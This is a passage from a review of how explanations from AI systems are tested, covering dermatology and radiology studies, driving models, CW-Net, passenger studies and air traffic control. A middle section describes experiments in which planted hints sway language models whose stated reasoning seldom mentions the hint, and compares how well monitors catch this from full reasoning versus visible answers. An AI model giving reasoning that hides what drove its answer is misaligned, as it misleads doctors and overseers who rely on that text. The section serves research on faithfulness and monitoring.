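Almost nothing is known about how explanations affect patients. None of the 51 studies measured whether patients recovered sooner, had fewer complications or lived longer, and only four took place during real or nearly real care. No study followed clinicians long enough to see whether they learned when to trust the AI, stopped reading the explanations or lost some of their own skill. He and colleagues' insulin software has been in use at a Shanghai hospital since December 2022, but in their experiment they assessed doctors' doses by comparing them with the specialists' doses,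 not by what happened to patients' blood sugar.

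## Can explanations written by language models be validated?

A radiologist can see when a heat map covers the wrong part of an X-ray, but errors in a language model's explanation can be harder to spot because the model can write as fluently in support of a wrong diagnosis as a right one. Validating such an explanation means testing whether it matches what the model that made the decision did, and whether readers can tell when to believe it.

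The right test for a written explanation depends on whether the model being explained wrote it or another model did. An added rationale is a language model's explanation of another model's output, as when Claude turned SHAP scores into a letter for the refused German applicant. The language model may have little or no information about how the other model works. Stated reasoning, also called a chain of thought, is text that a model writes before giving its own answer. This text can influence the answer, but the answer may also depend on things the text leaves out.

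### Written reasons for a skin diagnosis

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested added rationales in two experiments in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, published in Nature Medicine in August 2026. In one, 623 members of the public each looked at 12 photographs and decided whether each showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. In the other, 153 primary care physicians typed up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 skin conditions. For comparison, 320 medical students did the same task.

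The AI's diagnoses came from an image classifier, which correctly diagnosed 10 of the 12 photographs shown to the public and an average of 9.5 of the 12 shown to the physicians. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see its diagnosis and confidence level alone, or with a Grad-CAM heat map, similar images or a written explanation. Half answered before seeing the AI's output. The others saw it first and then reconsidered their answers without it.

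GPT-4V, a language model that can also process images, wrote the explanations. The researchers gave it the classifier's diagnosis, right or wrong, and asked it only to explain that diagnosis. They gave it no information about how the classifier had reached its decision, so its explanations could match the classifier's calculation only by chance.

The table shows how the public's accuracy changed with the AI's help, in percentage points.

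| What participants saw | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written explanations made people more likely to follow the AI in both cases, a pattern of over-reliance that overall accuracy can hide. The extra harm from wrong outputs, compared with the plain diagnosis, was statistically significant, but the differences in overall accuracy were not.

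If people reacted the same way to a worse classifier, they would be more accurate with written explanations than with the plain diagnosis as long as the classifier was right more than about 58% of the time. But a missed melanoma and a false alarm lower accuracy equally. Most of the improvement with AI was on harmless moles, so it mainly spared people unnecessary worry.

Participants were poor judges of the text. Three dermatologists rated the written explanations, and even those rated poor had an advantage of about 12 points over heat maps when the AI was right. Checking each sentence for factual errors would not have fixed this, because GPT-4V rarely described signs that were absent. It more often treated an ambiguous sign as evidence. For one unusual but harmless mole that the classifier had labelled a melanoma, it wrote that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". The experiment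 had no placebo text, so it can't show how much of the effect came from the content and how much from having something to read.

The physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time without help. The AI's diagnosis alone raised this by 25.8 points and the written explanation by 17.7. Zewe's MIT news article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that clinicians did best with the diagnosis alone. They did on average, but the margin of error for the 8.1-point difference runs from 21 points worse with written explanations to 4 points better. *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (Digital Health Insights, 2026), an account of the published article, gives the same figures for the physicians and notes that the difference was not significant.

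Wrong AI outputs hardly changed the physicians' accuracy, and *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from the lead researcher's department, Columbia DBMI, describes their expertise as a firewall. That description seems too strong. Someone who is right 11.5% of the time can't become much less accurate, and a physician who replaced their own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would show no change in accuracy.

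The comparison with students has a similar weakness. Xu and colleagues called participants deferential if they were right only in cases where the AI was right, and found more of them among students than among physicians. If the only choices are melanoma and mole, a participant who is wrong when the AI is wrong has agreed with it, but in an open-ended diagnosis, a student may be wrong because they didn't know the disease.

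Written explanations did have one apparent benefit for physicians. Their confidence matched their accuracy better with the explanations than without any AI, which could help a doctor decide when to refer a patient.

Showing the AI's output first seemed to make people more deferential. Among physicians given written explanations, the share who were deferential was 19 percentage points higher when the output came first, but each group had only about 19 physicians, so the difference is about four people.

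### Radiologists and step-by-step reasoning

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each. They randomly assigned the radiologists to work alone or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

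| | Brief diagnosis | Five diagnoses | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's own accuracy | 75% | 65% (first choice) | 80% |
| Radiologists' accuracy, compared with no AI | +5.0 points | +2.5 points | +12.2 points |
| Followed a right diagnosis with a right explanation | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Followed a wrong diagnosis with a wrong explanation | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Only the step-by-step group did significantly better than radiologists without AI. It also beat the brief-diagnosis group by 7.2 points, with an uncertainty range of 0.3 to 14.2 points. This is one of the more encouraging results for explanations in medicine.

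Spitzer and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to radiologists judging GPT-4's advice better. The table supports this only when step-by-step reasoning is compared with the list of five. Radiologists followed wrong advice as often with step-by-step reasoning as with a brief diagnosis, so the reasoning doesn't seem to have helped them catch mistakes.

Part of the gain probably came from better advice. GPT-4 got one more case in 20 right when it reasoned step by step. Since radiologists followed correct advice about 90% of the time, that extra case could account for up to 4.5 of the 7.2 points. The step-by-step group still had an advantage after adjusting statistically for whether GPT-4 was right. But step-by-step reasoning had no significant benefit in the cases where all three kinds of advice were equally right or wrong. In those cases, the step-by-step group's accuracy was 94.0%, compared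 with 89.6% for brief diagnoses and 95.8% for the list. These cases were easier, which left less room for improvement.

Doctors followed wrong advice worryingly often when it came as a list of five. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list may look complete and discourage doctors from considering anything else. However, GPT-4 made different mistakes in each format, so some of the difference between formats may come from how tempting the wrong answers were.

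A smaller experiment found that an explanation's format affected doctors' opinions more than their decisions. Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, gave 22 general practitioners a conversational AI's diagnoses of lung disease, explained by a decision tree, flowchart, table or highlighted text. The doctors trusted highlighted text most and found decision trees least demanding, but their accuracy did not differ significantly between formats. They were right more than 95% of the time even with the less reliable AI, so the task was probably too easy to reveal a difference.

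### Treating an explanation as a prediction

The dermatologists who rated GPT-4V's text judged whether it suited the photographs, which tests its plausibility. To test faithfulness, a researcher could use the text to predict how the classifier will behave. If the text gives an irregular border as the reason for a melanoma diagnosis, smoothing the border in the photograph should make the classifier less confident.

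Kim and colleagues built their May 2026 video-game benchmark on this idea. It has 41 scenarios and three computer-controlled players, trained to seek diamonds, hoard items or avoid attacking monsters. Two players may make the same move for different reasons, so knowing the game is not enough to explain either player.

A language model without any explanation tools wrote text that scored 0.99 out of 1 for fluency and 0.98 for relevance, but only 14% of the predictions drawn from that text were correct. Having a language model reflect on a draft and rewrite it raised this to only 18%. The paper's own method reached 46%, which still left more than half of the predictions wrong. Its improvement therefore came from testing the claims against the player, not from the rewriting.

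The benchmark has limits besides the uneven difficulty of the predictions. The same language model wrote the explanations and drew the predictions from them, and no people took part, so a high score doesn't show that a person would understand the player better. The method also requires someone to edit the input and run the model again. That is easy with a loan application but harder with a photograph, and a hospital may not have enough access to software it has bought to do this.

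A language model's general knowledge can also inflate its score. On familiar datasets about diabetes, credit and re-arrest, the language model without tools scored 0.74, where guessing would score 0.5. The method that tested its claims scored 0.70. Kim and colleagues then removed each model's most important input and retrained the model. The score of the language model without tools fell to either 0.60 or 0.68 (the paper gives both figures), while the method that tested its claims scored 0.71. A lender could use the same test to check whether its explanations describe its own model or just credit risk in general.

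### Planting a cue

With stated reasoning, the difficulty is that nobody has a full list of what influenced the answer. Researchers get round this by adding an influence themselves:

1. Ask a question that the model answers correctly.
2. Ask it again with a cue that points to a wrong answer, such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B."
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the cue's answer.
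4. Count how many of the stated explanations acknowledge the cue.

*CRoS* (2026), a paper on training models to reason more faithfully, uses this score:

faithfulness = (switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the cue) / (all answers that switched to the cue's answer)

If a cue changes 60 answers and the reasoning acknowledges it in 15 of them, the score is 15/60 = 25%.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial models from 2025 on 100 medical exam questions with wrong hints added. ChatGPT-5 chose the hinted answer 74% of the time, Claude 4.1 Opus 80% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 85%. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint about half the time, and the other two models' explanations almost never did. Mentioning the hint did not make Claude much less likely to follow it. Such a direct hint resembles an instruction from the user, so models may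 be less easily swayed by a misleading detail in a patient's notes.

Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, compared two kinds of cue on 8,627 questions. One was a false clinical claim that supported a wrong answer, and the other simply asserted that the wrong answer was correct. Every model followed the bare assertion more often. GPT-5.4 followed it 49% of the time, compared with 21% for the false claim.

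They then checked 1,153 of the questions to see whether the models mentioned the cue. The table covers the answer a user sees, not the longer reasoning before it.

| | False evidence: not mentioned | Not mentioned but followed | Assertion: not mentioned | Not mentioned but followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (14B version) | 10% | 1% | 73% | 64% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 54% | 8% | 93% | 67% |
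| GPT-5.4 | 52% | 1% | 87% | 53% |

GPT-5.4 did not mention the assertion in 87% of its answers, and 61% of those answers (53% of all answers) chose the wrong option the assertion pointed to. When the cue was false evidence, most answers that did not mention it had also ignored it, so they had no influence to acknowledge. Counting every omission as unfaithful would therefore exaggerate the problem, which is why the *CRoS* formula includes only answers that switched.

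The reasoning before the answer was much more informative and mentioned the cue 81% to 98% of the time. When a language model read an open model's full reasoning and had guidance on what to look for, it caught 78% of misled decisions, with 5% false alarms. It caught at most 32% from the visible answers alone. Companies with the most advanced models usually withhold the full reasoning, so a hospital that buys one of these models may have only the less informative text to check.

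Researchers disagree about whether reasoning is unfaithful if it doesn't mention the cue. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without naming the cue, and gives examples in which the cue changed the reasoning itself. In one, the model reinterpreted an "electrical path" as a physical path that had to stay clear, which led it to the hinted answer.

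An experiment by Linzmayer and Elhadad supports part of this argument. They took 40 pieces of reasoning in which DeepSeek-R1 had followed a cue without mentioning it, and pasted the opening of each into the same question without the cue. The more they pasted, the more often the model gave the wrong answer, so the reasoning did influence the answer. But reasoning that leaves out the cue would not warn a doctor that a diagnosis came from an error in the patient's record.

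Researchers can also remove the evidence that a model cites. Afolabi and colleagues blanked out the part of the question quoted in each reasoning step, one step at a time, and the answer changed only about 10% of the time. They see this as a sign of unfaithfulness, but medical questions often contain several clues to the same diagnosis. Removing one clue may not change the answer if another is enough, as with the applicant who had missed two kinds of payment.

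They also report that removing steps corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than it made correct answers wrong. That comparison is weak because the models had initially answered only 8 to 14 of the 100 questions wrongly. Overall, removing steps made all three models slightly less accurate.

### Do driving models act on the reasons they state?

Some experimental driving models write a reason, such as "Nudge right due to the stopped truck", before they produce a path for the car. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, changed the reasons in four such models, left the camera images alone and measured how far the path moved. Because even harmless rewording can shift the path, they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase:

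effect = (path change after altering the reason) − (path change after paraphrasing it)

The table gives this effect as a percentage of how far the path moved when the researchers blanked out the cameras. ORION's figures come from a different set of driving scenes.

| Model | Reason deleted | Decision negated | Decision rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 26% | 1% | 10% |
| ORION | 7% | 4% | −1% |
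| Alpamayo-R1 | 7% | 3% | 15% |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0% | 18% | 19% |

Removing the text affected AutoVLA and ORION more than changing its meaning did. Only Alpamayo-1.5 was consistently affected by changes in meaning, but the effect was at most a fifth as large as that of blanking the cameras.

A small effect isn't necessarily bad for safety. If someone changes "nudge right" to "nudge left" while the cameras still show a truck on the left, a good driving model should ignore the text. But the results are a problem for anyone who wants to use the text as an explanation, for example after a crash.

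Manalu and colleagues also compared the unedited reasons with the paths. When AutoVLA's text gave a direction, the car's path ended on that side in 187 of 202 scenes from one dataset and 66 of 74 from another. For Alpamayo-1.5, text and path agreed in only 71 of 155 scenes, about what would be expected by chance.

This reverses the editing test's ranking, where Alpamayo-1.5 depended most on its text. AutoVLA's reasons and paths may agree because both come from the same images, not because the reasons determine the path. Alpamayo-1.5's poor result may partly reflect the measure, which uses only the path's endpoint. A car that nudges left around an obstacle and returns to its lane could end on either side of its original line of travel.

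In a third test, the researchers digitally removed the object that a model had given as its reason, such as a stopped truck. The new reasons no longer mentioned the object, which suggests the text responds to the scene. But the path did not always match the new reason.

In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that understand a scene better also drive better. They asked 13 models questions such as whether the car would still have gone ahead if the light had been red, and compared the paths that models produced under the changed conditions with reference paths. The best model answered 70.6% correctly, and four did worse than chance. Models with better answers did not produce more accurate paths. With so few models, the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship, and some tasks required paths in the past, which driving models don't normally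 produce.

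## Do explanations help drivers, passengers and air traffic controllers?

A driving model can produce a written reason that doesn't match the path it follows. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, tried to rule this out with CW-Net (concept-wrapper network). It describes each situation using concepts, such as "close to cyclist", and chooses the car's path using only those concepts. The researchers, from MIT and the self-driving car company Motional, tested it in a real car on a closed course. They released the work as a preprint, and Nature published a later version in September 2026.

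### How CW-Net chooses a path

CW-Net explains the planner, the part of the software that decides where the car should go. The planner doesn't process camera images itself. It receives a map, a route and a list of the objects that the car's perception software has detected, and then works in three steps:

1. It summarises the scene and proposes several possible paths.
2. It combines the summary with each path to produce a list of numbers.
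3. Its final layer uses those numbers to score how closely each path resembles human driving, and the car follows the path with the highest score.

Kenny and colleagues trained the planner on 80 hours of expert driving. They then replaced the final layer with a concept classifier, C, followed by a new scoring layer, R′:

score of path *i* = R′( C( zᵢ ) )

Here zᵢ is the list of numbers for path *i*. The classifier turns it into a probability for each concept, and the new layer turns those probabilities into a score. A dashboard shows the driver the probabilities for the chosen path.

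The researchers trained the classifier to match the labels of recorded driving scenes, and trained the scoring layer to pick the same paths as the original planner. They left the rest of the network unchanged. In simulations, the car's driving performance changed by less than 1% on every measure.

### Three surprises on the test track

An experienced safety driver sat behind the wheel during the tests, with an engineer and a researcher in the car. In three situations, the dashboard led the driver to reconsider why the car had stopped.

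In the first, the car kept stopping just before a passenger pick-up and drop-off zone. The driver thought the zone was the cause, but the dashboard showed a high probability for "close to another vehicle", and there were parked cars nearby. When the driver moved the car away from them, the probability fell and the car set off again.

In the second case, the car repeatedly braked beside a traffic cone. The driver blamed the cone, but the probability of the concept "approaching stopped vehicle" had risen shortly before the car stopped, although there was no vehicle ahead. When the researchers removed the cone and repeated the test, the car braked in the same place, and its speed and the concept's probability followed almost the same pattern as before.

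The third situation was more dangerous. The car always stopped safely for a cyclist, but the probability of "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. The driver noticed this and began switching on self-driving mode at lower speeds. The researchers later found that the perception software had detected the cyclist, but the planner had no inputs for cyclists and had chosen paths that would have hit the rider. A separate system of fixed safety rules had overruled the planner and stopped the car.

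The cyclist case is a good argument for explanations because the car's behaviour alone gave the driver no reason to worry. An engineer might also have found the fault by checking the planner's list of inputs, but the driver didn't have that list and had to decide how fast to approach.

The cone test is the most convincing follow-up check because it changed one thing and kept the location the same. It showed that the car braked even without the cone, but not that the planner had misidentified something as a stopped vehicle, since anything else at that location could have caused the braking. Moving the car away from the parked cars was a weaker test because it also changed the car's position relative to the pick-up zone.

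### Is the explanation causally faithful?

Kenny and colleagues call CW-Net's explanations causally faithful because the planner's decision has to pass through the concepts, which is a real advantage over post-hoc explanations. That advantage doesn't apply to the test with parked cars, where the researchers used a version of CW-Net that computed the concepts alongside the decision, so the concepts did not determine the path.

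Even in the main version, a concept's name may not describe what it responds to. The classifier's "approaching stopped vehicle" output might respond to many situations in which human drivers stop. It would then rise before the car braked, as it did beside the cone, and its name would mislead the driver. Researchers could test whether the output caused the braking by setting it to zero in a simulation and seeing whether the car still stopped. They would also have to test the name, by checking whether the output rises for stopped vehicles and stays low when the car brakes for other reasons.

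The preprint's results give some reason to doubt the names. Averaged over the concepts, the classifier found 77% of the scenes that had a given label, but only 23% of its detections were correct. Its average F1 score, which combines these two measures and is 1 for a perfect classifier, was 0.31, and its score for cyclists was 0.00. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* reports that training on 130 million examples lets CW-Net identify concepts accurately in a wide range of settings, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* notes that the Nature version's supplementary results also show classification errors.

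An explanation can be faithful even when it reports a wrong detection. If the planner braked because it had wrongly detected a stopped vehicle, "approaching stopped vehicle" is the correct reason for the stop, and an engineer would want to know it. But a driver who sees a wrong concept can't tell whether the planner is wrong about the road or the concept has a misleading name.

The percentages on the dashboard can also be misleading, because the planner's choice depends on how the concepts differ between paths. Suppose a scoring layer doubles the probability of "approaching stopped vehicle" and adds the probability of "close to another vehicle":

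| Path | Approaching stopped vehicle | Close to another vehicle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 60% | 72% | 1.92 |
| Drive on | 30% | 72% | 1.32 |

The planner stops the car, and the dashboard shows the first row. Being close to another vehicle added the same amount to both scores, so it didn't affect the choice, and the car stopped because of the other concept. But the driver would probably conclude that the car stopped because it was close to another vehicle, since 72% is the larger number.

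The same formula shows that the concepts can't describe only the scene. If they did, every path would have the same probabilities and score, and the planner would have no basis for choosing. The classifier's outputs must therefore contain some information about the path, though a name like "close to cyclist" doesn't suggest this.

CW-Net also explains only one step in a longer process. It chooses among paths proposed by another part of the planner, so if all of them involve braking, the concepts cannot explain why the car brakes. Kenny and colleagues left a fourth event out of their results because the part that proposes paths had caused the braking. In the cyclist case, the backup safety system caused the braking after the planner had made its decision. *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, Motional's account of the research, claims that "If the car brakes, it's because a given concept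 triggered it" (Tomov, 2026), but it also describes the cyclist case, in which no concept triggered the braking.

A low probability is ambiguous too. The cyclist reading was low because the planner had no information about cyclists, but a badly trained classifier could produce the same reading even if the planner was reacting to cyclists through other concepts. Slowing down was sensible either way. A driver who saw many low readings when there was no danger might stop paying attention to the dashboard.

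### Can other people predict the car's behaviour?

One safety driver's experience can't show whether CW-Net would help drivers in general, so for the preprint, Kenny and colleagues recreated the three situations online for 120 people. The comparison group read a generic explanation as a placebo. Participants then rated how much they agreed with the driver's original, mistaken idea of why the car had stopped.

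On a seven-point scale, average agreement was 3.37 when people saw CW-Net's explanations and 5.46 when they saw the generic ones. This difference is very large, but it mostly shows that people believed what they read. Someone told that the car stopped because of a nearby vehicle will be less inclined to blame the pick-up zone, and a false explanation might have changed their minds just as much. The driver was wrong in all three situations. The study would have been more informative with cases in which the driver was right and CW-Net's concept was wrong. The classifier's low precision suggests such cases could be common.

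The Nature version includes studies of whether people can predict what the car will do, which is a better measure of understanding. According to The Rundown, one study involved nine experts from Motional and 30 non-experts. Another analysed data from 99 participants and compared CW-Net's concepts with information about the car's speed and steering, a demanding comparison because speed and steering also help people predict the car's next move. MIT News reports that the explanations significantly improved predictions, and The Rundown adds that in the study of 99 people this included predictions of surprising events.

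The recordings for that study came from public roads in Las Vegas, with a person driving the car manually. The results are therefore weaker evidence of whether someone could predict, and safely take over from, a car driving itself. On their project page, which The Rundown cites, the researchers call CW-Net a proof of concept, tested in limited scenarios with one type of planner. Drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities, and the researchers warn that a commercial display must not distract them. A warning that takes several seconds to understand could help a test engineer but be too slow for a driver approaching a cyclist.

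Valeo (2025), a French supplier of car parts, also used prediction to measure understanding when it tested counterfactual explanations for a driving model. For example, if the model's output is that the car can move into the left lane, the software edits the image until the output changes. A user can limit the edits to one part of the scene, such as the road or a particular car.

| | No explanation | Counterfactual images |
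|---|---|---|
| People in the group | 20 | 20 |
| Model's decisions predicted correctly | 52% | 70% |
| People who detected a bias in the model | 0% | 65% |

The result for bias is striking, even though the groups were small. With 13 successes out of 20, the true rate could be anywhere from about 40% to 85%, which is still far above zero. In the experiment by Adebayo and colleagues, heat maps did not help people recognise faulty models. A counterfactual image may be easier to use because it shows a change that reversed the decision. But the two experiments used different models and tasks, and Valeo's comparison group had no placebo images to study.

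### What makes passengers comfortable?

A safety driver has to decide when to intervene, but a passenger in a fully self-driving car usually can't do much in response to an explanation. Passenger studies therefore tend to ask how people feel. For example, in *The Impact of Explanation Design on User Perception in Autonomous Driving Scenarios*, Jin, Fang and colleagues (2025) compared rational explanations, emotional explanations and no explanation. They showed 270 people simulated videos of a car following another vehicle, changing lanes and braking in an emergency. Participants rated their satisfaction, trust, emotional experience, sense of risk and willingness to use such a car. These ratings don't show whether participants understood why the car had braked.

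Comfort is a particularly poor measure when the car makes mistakes. Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025), in *A transparency paradox*, varied how specific the explanations were and how well the car detected its surroundings. Passengers in their driving simulator became more anxious when specific explanations revealed the car's detection errors. That anxiety was a reasonable response to accurate information. A company that chose explanations by how safe passengers felt would have a reason to prefer vague ones when its cars performed badly.

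CW-Net's cyclist reading would have failed a test of comfort for the same reason. It made the driver more cautious about a car that seemed to be stopping perfectly, and that caution was the benefit for a safety driver.

The table shows what each study can support.

| Study | What participants did | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Kenny and colleagues, preprint | Rated a mistaken account of why the car stopped | Belief in the explanation |
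| Kenny and colleagues, Nature version | Predicted the car's behaviour | Understanding |
| Valeo | Predicted a model's decisions and looked for a bias | Understanding |
| Omeiza and colleagues | Rode in a simulator | Feelings of safety and anxiety |
| Jin and colleagues | Watched videos | Satisfaction, trust and other attitudes |

Passengers' opinions of a car's explanations and of its driving can also affect each other. In simulated drives, people rated the car's driving lower when its explanations contained errors, even though the driving was the same. The lower ratings are reasonable if the errors come from the planner, because a planner that misidentifies hazards may soon cause an accident. But if a separate language model wrote the explanations and the planner works well, the lower ratings are a mistake.

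People may also prefer explanations that are less useful for predicting what a model will do. They tend to rate explanations that give the purpose of a car's action, such as slowing down to let someone cross, above counterfactuals, even though counterfactuals helped Valeo's participants make such predictions. Explanations of purpose might still suit passengers, who mainly want to know that the car has a sensible reason for braking, but counterfactuals are more useful to engineers looking for faults.

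Passengers who can ask their own questions want to know more than the reason for a single manoeuvre. In one experiment, people watched recorded drives and questioned a simulated car. They asked what it had noticed and whether it was working properly, and they disputed some of its decisions. A fixed message such as "braking for pedestrian" would answer few of these questions. Because researchers simulated the car's replies, the experiment did not test whether a real car could answer accurately.

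### Advice for air traffic controllers

Air traffic controllers resemble safety drivers more than passengers, because they have to act on what a system recommends. When two aircraft are on course to pass too close, a controller can tell one of them to turn, climb, descend or change speed. Several solutions may be safe, so an AI can give good advice that differs from what the controller had planned.

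It is hard to evaluate explanations by how often controllers accept automated advice. In a simulator, the European research project MUFASA showed controllers their own earlier solutions, disguised as advice from an automated system. The controllers accepted these more often than advice based on a colleague's different solution, but they still rejected some of them. Acceptance therefore depended partly on whether the advice suited the controller's style, and partly on something other than its content.

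A later European project, MAHALO, built on this by studying whether an AI should solve conflicts the way a particular controller would or make its reasoning easier to see. Its simulator trials varied both, which matters because advice that resembles a controller's own solution may need little explanation. ARTIMATION, another project from the same period, tested different ways of displaying a conflict-resolution algorithm's reasoning.

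A controller who accepts an unsafe turn because it came with a clear diagram could cause a collision, while rejecting a safe turn in favour of an equally safe climb does no harm. Simulators are better suited to studying this error than most hospital and bank studies, because researchers can include unsafe advice without endangering anyone and then measure how close the aircraft come to each other.

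The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published guidance on machine learning that separates two uses of explanations. Engineers, certifiers and accident investigators need explanations that help them examine how a system works or why it failed. Pilots and controllers need explanations during operations, and for them EASA asks for:

- a clear and unambiguous presentation
- information relevant to the decision they have to make
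- a level of detail that suits the task, the situation and their expertise
- timing that leaves them able to act
- further detail on request, where this is appropriate

CW-Net shows why the two uses need separate tests. Its percentages helped researchers decide which fault to look for, but drivers needed time to interpret them, and that delay would be a serious weakness in a cockpit or control room. An investigator would also need more than the concepts, because in the cyclist case the planner's record alone would not have shown what stopped the car.

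## Do good scores on automatic measures predict usefulness?

Experiments with clinicians, analysts or controllers are slow and expensive, so most researchers score explanations automatically. This would be a reasonable shortcut if explanations with better scores also helped people more. A few studies have checked whether they do by scoring explanations and testing the same ones on people.

### Comparing scores with people's performance

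Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, showed 320 people photographs with an image classifier's label and confidence, and asked whether each label was right. Some participants also saw a heat map. The researchers then compared people's accuracy on the photographs the classifier had labelled correctly with three scores for how well the heat map matched a box drawn around the object.

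The highest correlation was 0.22, for Grad-CAM maps of varied everyday photographs, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A correlation of 0.22 means the score accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's accuracy. For Grad-CAM maps of dog breeds, and for a second method on both sets of photographs, the correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07. But these scores measure plausibility, so the result is weak evidence about faithfulness. People could also see the object for themselves, so a badly placed heat map may not have reduced their accuracy much.

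Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested a faithfulness measure, the deletion curve. They recruited 1,150 people online, who studied photographs alongside a classifier's answers, with or without heat maps, then predicted its answers for new photographs without heat maps. The three tasks used a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the background, one that sorted leaves into two plant families, and one that often confused kit foxes with red foxes.

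The table shows accuracy after training with heat maps, divided by accuracy after training without them. A figure above 1 means the heat maps helped.

| Heat map | Wolves and huskies | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
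| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Placebo, unrelated to the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Methods with better deletion scores were no more useful, and possibly slightly less so. The most useful method also changed with the task, which no single score for a method could predict. However, with only six methods, a correlation within one task would have to be stronger than about 0.8 to be statistically significant. Deletion curves are also unreliable, so they could correlate weakly with usefulness even if faithfulness matters.

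Real explanation methods also differ in appearance and complexity, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of faithfulness. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, avoided this problem by creating their own explanations. They showed 200 people wavy lines that a simulated AI sorted into two classes, depending on whether a short stretch contained an added peak or dip. Other peaks and dips made that stretch hard to find without help. A heat map marked the right stretch for some groups, but for others the researchers shifted the marking to one side. Participants practised on 20 lines with feedback, then predicted the AI's answer for 20 more.

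| Share of the marking in the right place | Correct predictions | People who could describe the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50%. This is the best evidence so far that faithfulness affects understanding, but understanding doesn't improve steadily as faithfulness rises. Improving the marking from 55% to 70% made no meaningful difference. The effect of improving it from 85% to 100% is uncertain, with a margin of error from about 15 points better to 2 points worse. Even with perfect markings, many people did little better than guess, while others predicted very well. With markings at 70% or below, nobody got more than 75% right.

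Accuracy therefore seems to have been necessary for doing well at this task, but not sufficient. The task was deliberately meaningless, so participants had no prior knowledge to rely on, whereas a fraud analyst or doctor has plenty and might notice a misplaced explanation or manage without it.

Evidence about counterfactuals is more limited. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) asked 167 people to rate 85 counterfactuals and compared the ratings with seven automatic measures, such as how many inputs changed. Correlations were generally weak and varied between datasets, and combining the measures didn't reliably help. With 25 to 30 counterfactuals per dataset, the study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.5 or more. It also collected opinions, which are a poor guide to usefulness, so it can't show whether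 the measures predict better decisions.

### Simulated users

Another way to avoid a large user study is to train a model to stand in for the user. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, did this in three steps:

1. Collect many examples of what a participant would see, such as a loan application with its SHAP scores, and attach the correct answer to the participant's task.
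2. Train a separate model to produce that answer from the same information.
3. Test the model on new examples, then repeat the process for each explanation method.

If the simulated user does much better with one method's explanations, those explanations contain information relevant to the task. Chen and colleagues compared simulated users with people on three tasks. They used results from an earlier experiment by Hase and Bansal for the first task, and recruited 20 people online for each kind of information in the other two. The fault in the third task was that the average age had replaced the real ages of some high earners.

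| Task | Information | Simulated user | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict a model's output | No explanation | 89% | 71% |
| | LIME | 100% | 82% |
| Say whether raising an input raises the output | No explanation | 60% | 49% |
| | SHAP | 65% | 41% |
| | LIME | 100% | 69% |
| Detect a fault in the training data | Outputs only | 67% | 41% |
| | LIME | 76% | 48% |
| | SHAP | 100% | 67% |

The simulated users did best with the explanations that helped people most, while the other automatic measures failed to identify those explanations. However, small differences in the simulated users' performance did not reliably predict usefulness to people. On the second task, SHAP gave the simulated user a five-point advantage, but people with SHAP did no better than guessing. None of these results came from tasks that people were doing as part of their actual jobs.

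In *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations*, Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023) tried the approach on the second fraud experiment. For each kind of information, they trained a simulated analyst on 1,000 payments and tested it on the 500 that the real analysts had judged with that information. The table shows the share of possible revenue lost (PDR), so lower is better. The last column shows how the retailer's fraud model did alone on the same payments.

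| Information | Simulated analyst | Real analysts | Fraud model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and score | 9.7% | 9.2% | 13.3% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 7.1% | 10.0% | 10.2% |
| With TreeSHAP | 8.1% | 9.7% | 10.9% |
| With LIME | 10.3% | 11.6% | 16.4% |

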